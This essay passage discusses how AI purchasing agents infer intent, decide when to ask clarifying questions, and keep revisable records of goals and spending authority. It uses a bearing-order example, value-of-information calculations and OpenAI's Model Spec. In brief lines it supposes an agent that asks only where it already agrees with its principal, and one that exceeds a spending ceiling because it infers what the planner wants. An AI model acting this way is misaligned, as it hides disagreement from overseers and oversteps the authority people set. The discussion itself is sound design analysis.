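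Contracts between people work despite their gaps because they include implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since the reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because breaking it would be bad manners, and courts and employers would treat it as wrong.

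Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not reliably replace this understanding, because the vase does not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems draw on norms from outside the reward function.

Language models have learned a great deal about such norms from text since 2018, and a current model would very likely avoid the vase without being given a rule. But some of the implied terms in the bearing order are local. If the warehouse never accepts deliveries during its Friday stocktake, the planner may take that for granted, and an agent can't learn it from public text.

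### Treating the request as evidence

An agent can allow for an incomplete request by treating it as evidence of what the principal wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2016 as the assistance game. The person and the agent share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The agent has to learn this from what the person says and does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the game to language-model agents. Their agent updates its belief b about each possible intent θ like this:

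$$
b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta) \cdot \pi^{\text{user}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)
$$

The last term is the probability that a user with intent θ would say or do what this user just did (a) in the current situation (s). Suppose the agent thinks the planner is equally likely to want the bearings to keep Line 3 from stopping at the weekend or to have all 500 ready for an overhaul on Tuesday. The agent expects her to stress Friday with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If she does, the agent's estimate of the probability that the line is at risk rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

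Now suppose that no supplier can deliver all 500 by Friday. The agent can have 450 on Friday or 500 on Monday, and the wrong choice has a price:

| Choice | Loss if line 3 would stop | Loss if the overhaul needs all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 on Friday | 0 | 3,000 euros |
| 500 on Monday | 8,000 euros | 0 |

Choosing Friday has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 euros, and choosing Monday one of 0.8 × 8,000 = 6,400. If the agent has to decide alone, it should choose Friday. It could also ask. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for this choice, which amounts to:

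$$
\text{NetVoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c
$$

U is the value of an action a, y is a possible answer to the question q, and c is the cost of asking. The agent asks q when the result is positive. A clear answer from the planner would remove the expected loss of 600 euros, so the question is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The agent should ask if she is at her desk and the interruption costs 50 euros, but it should order the 450 if she is on a long flight and waiting for her would cost 1,000 euros.

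If p is the probability that line 3 would stop, the question is worth the smaller of 8,000p and 3,000(1 − p) euros. Its value is highest, at about 2,180 euros, when p is about 0.27. At p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about the purpose, the value is 1,500 euros. An agent that asks until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level will therefore ask too much in some cases and too little in others. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a closely related measure, expected regret, to study when people ask instead of acting.

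The planner might also correct the agent without being asked. Suppose she reads every order confirmation and can still change the order that afternoon for 100 euros. If the agent expects to need a correction one time in five, acting first costs 20 euros on average, less than the 50 euros it costs to ask. If she overlooks half the confirmations, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 3,000) = 310 euros, and the agent should ask.

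Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system, REVOIR, that makes comparisons like these. A language model proposes several possible intents and gives each a weight. The system then simulates the answers or corrections it might receive, estimates how much they would improve its next action, and asks only if it estimates that asking is better than not asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. But language models simulated the users, so the results don't show how well the system would judge a busy planner's patience.

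Ordinary reasoning agents did worse at deciding when to ask, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Thinking longer may have made them more confident in one reading of the request. But counting an agent's questions wouldn't show whether it asks about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a strategic system could ask mainly where it already agrees with the person, and proceed without asking where it doesn't.

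In an assistance game, the agent still has to store what it has learned. REVOIR's weighted list of intents is therefore also an intent component, but it contains several candidate goals, whereas the planner's record would contain one.

An agent should not apply this kind of inference to everything in the record. If it treated the 12,000-euro ceiling only as evidence of what the planner wants, it might reason that she would pay 13,000 to avoid a stoppage. It could be right about her wishes, but she may have no authority to spend that much.

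### Building in revision

Ferreira proposes a theory of agents that act on a person's behalf over long periods, and gives each intention its own conditions for continuing and stopping. The theory has not been tried in an experiment. It defines an intention as:

$$
i = (g_i,\ p_i,\ \kappa_i,\ \tau_i,\ \mathcal{B}_i)
$$

For the bearing order, the five parts could be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target (g) | 500 bearings in the warehouse by Friday |
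| Priority (p) | Above routine restocking |
| Persistence condition (κ) | Line 3 is on next week's production schedule |
| Termination condition (τ) | The bearings have arrived, or the planner has cancelled |
| Permitted behaviours (B) | Request quotes, order from vetted suppliers, chase the delivery |

Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies were general rules for dropping intentions. Here the planner can set a condition that suits this order, and a program can check it against the production schedule daily.

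Such conditions only cover changes that somebody foresaw, so the record also needs an expiry date. The Friday order could expire on Saturday, while the standing goal of supplying line 3 could need renewal every three months. The owner should get a warning a few days before a standing goal expires, or the line could stop because nobody renewed it. Expiry periods should not be very short, because people who have to renew a goal every week soon stop reading it.

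The owner should usually be a role, such as "planner for line 3", rather than a named person, because people leave. The two directors in the procurement case might have been less of a problem if the approval list had listed their positions and the agent had looked up who held them.

Ferreira also wants every update to record its origin, leave earlier versions identifiable and be reversible where possible. These requirements are useful for interpretations as well as goals. As in the Agent Operating System's design, the planner's words can stay as she wrote them while the agent adds its reading that "by Friday" means unloaded by 17:00. If she meant Friday morning, she can correct that reading and find the orders that relied on it.

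A principal can give ordinary instructions within the authority already on record, but must deliberately amend the record to change that authority. Under Ferreira's rules, the ceiling of 12,000 euros would still apply if the planner typed "just get them, whatever it costs". To raise it, the planner would have to amend the record the same way she created it, assuming she has the authority to change the limit. An email from the supplier asking for a larger order counts only as evidence, even if it sounds like an instruction. The agent may learn from experience which suppliers are reliable, but it must not change its limits based on what it learns.

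A change is harder to apply to work the agent has already handed on. If the planner cuts the order from 500 bearings to 350 on Wednesday, a quoting agent may still be asking for 500, and the scheduling agent may have booked space for them. In Ferreira's theory, an agent further down the chain can never have more authority than the one above gave it, so a tighter limit should apply to all of them, but they still have to be told about it.

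A company can put a version number on every delegated task. When the planner changes a task's record, the controller sends the new version to each agent that received the old one, and refuses any payment that still carries the old number. The agents can finish harmless work, such as reading a quote, but have to update before they commit the company to anything.

The supplier is outside this system, so if it has already accepted an order for 500, changing the record doesn't release the company from the contract. The agent's new task is to ask for a reduction, and the planner may have to choose between paying a cancellation fee and keeping 150 spare bearings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the terms of a first contract determine how the parties bargain over a new one. A planner who expects to change her mind might therefore pay slightly more for a supplier that accepts changes until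 Thursday.

### Whether better models make the record redundant

Keeping a stated intent up to date takes work, and a capable model may not need one. It could infer from the planner's emails, the production schedule and past orders that the bearings are for line 3 and that the line is about to close. A fixed record would then be extra work at best, and at worst would hold the model to a goal it could have recognised as obsolete.

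Some of the earlier experiments support this objection. Stronger models gained less from reminders and, in PushBench's search tasks, no longer needed a specialised controller. A company that builds elaborate supports around one model may find that the next model gains little from them.

OpenAI has moved its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. The Spec still treats instructions as normally the clearest sign of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it now also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding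 of what people want, and it drops most of the detailed guidance on style.

The same document warns against relying too much on inference. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises models which follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases nobody anticipated. But the passage also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

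The change is also smaller than it may sound. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its strictest prohibitions and its order of authority essentially unchanged. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. Although OpenAI now relies more on judgement, it keeps a written standard, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that more capable and widely used systems need a clear public framework. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which would be hard to establish without a text to compare them with.

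Better inference reduces the need for questions. In the bearing example, an agent that is 99% sure line 3 would stop should not spend 50 euros on asking, because the answer is worth only 30. This holds only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If it is right only 80% of the time when it is 99% sure, it will skip questions that are worth 600 euros. The reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, which is a reason to test whether an agent's confidence is accurate before relying on it.

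An agent cannot infer an intent that was never decided or that left no trace in the files it reads. If production and finance have never settled how much stock to hold, the company has no priority for the agent to find. A model can predict how the dispute would end, but somebody with authority still has to settle it. The planner may also have agreed to close line 3 in a phone call that nobody recorded.

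Inferring intent can also give different answers each time. The purchasing agent, the scheduling agent and the payment software might each read the same emails and reach different conclusions about how many bearings the company wants. A new model might read them differently from the old one, so an upgrade could change the agent's priorities without anybody deciding to change them. A stored figure of 350 gives all of them the same number and lets an auditor see who set it and when.

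The objection is therefore strongest against records that spell out what a competent reader could work out, such as lists of steps, definitions of ordinary words and detailed style rules. Companies should expect to delete much of this material as models improve. The objection is much weaker against spending limits, owners' names and stopping conditions, because people have to decide these.

A capable model can also help keep those entries current. If the record contains a standing order for line 3 but the production schedule shows the line closing, the agent should hold the next purchase and ask the owner which is right. The agent would be using its judgement to find the outdated entry, but only the planner could change it.
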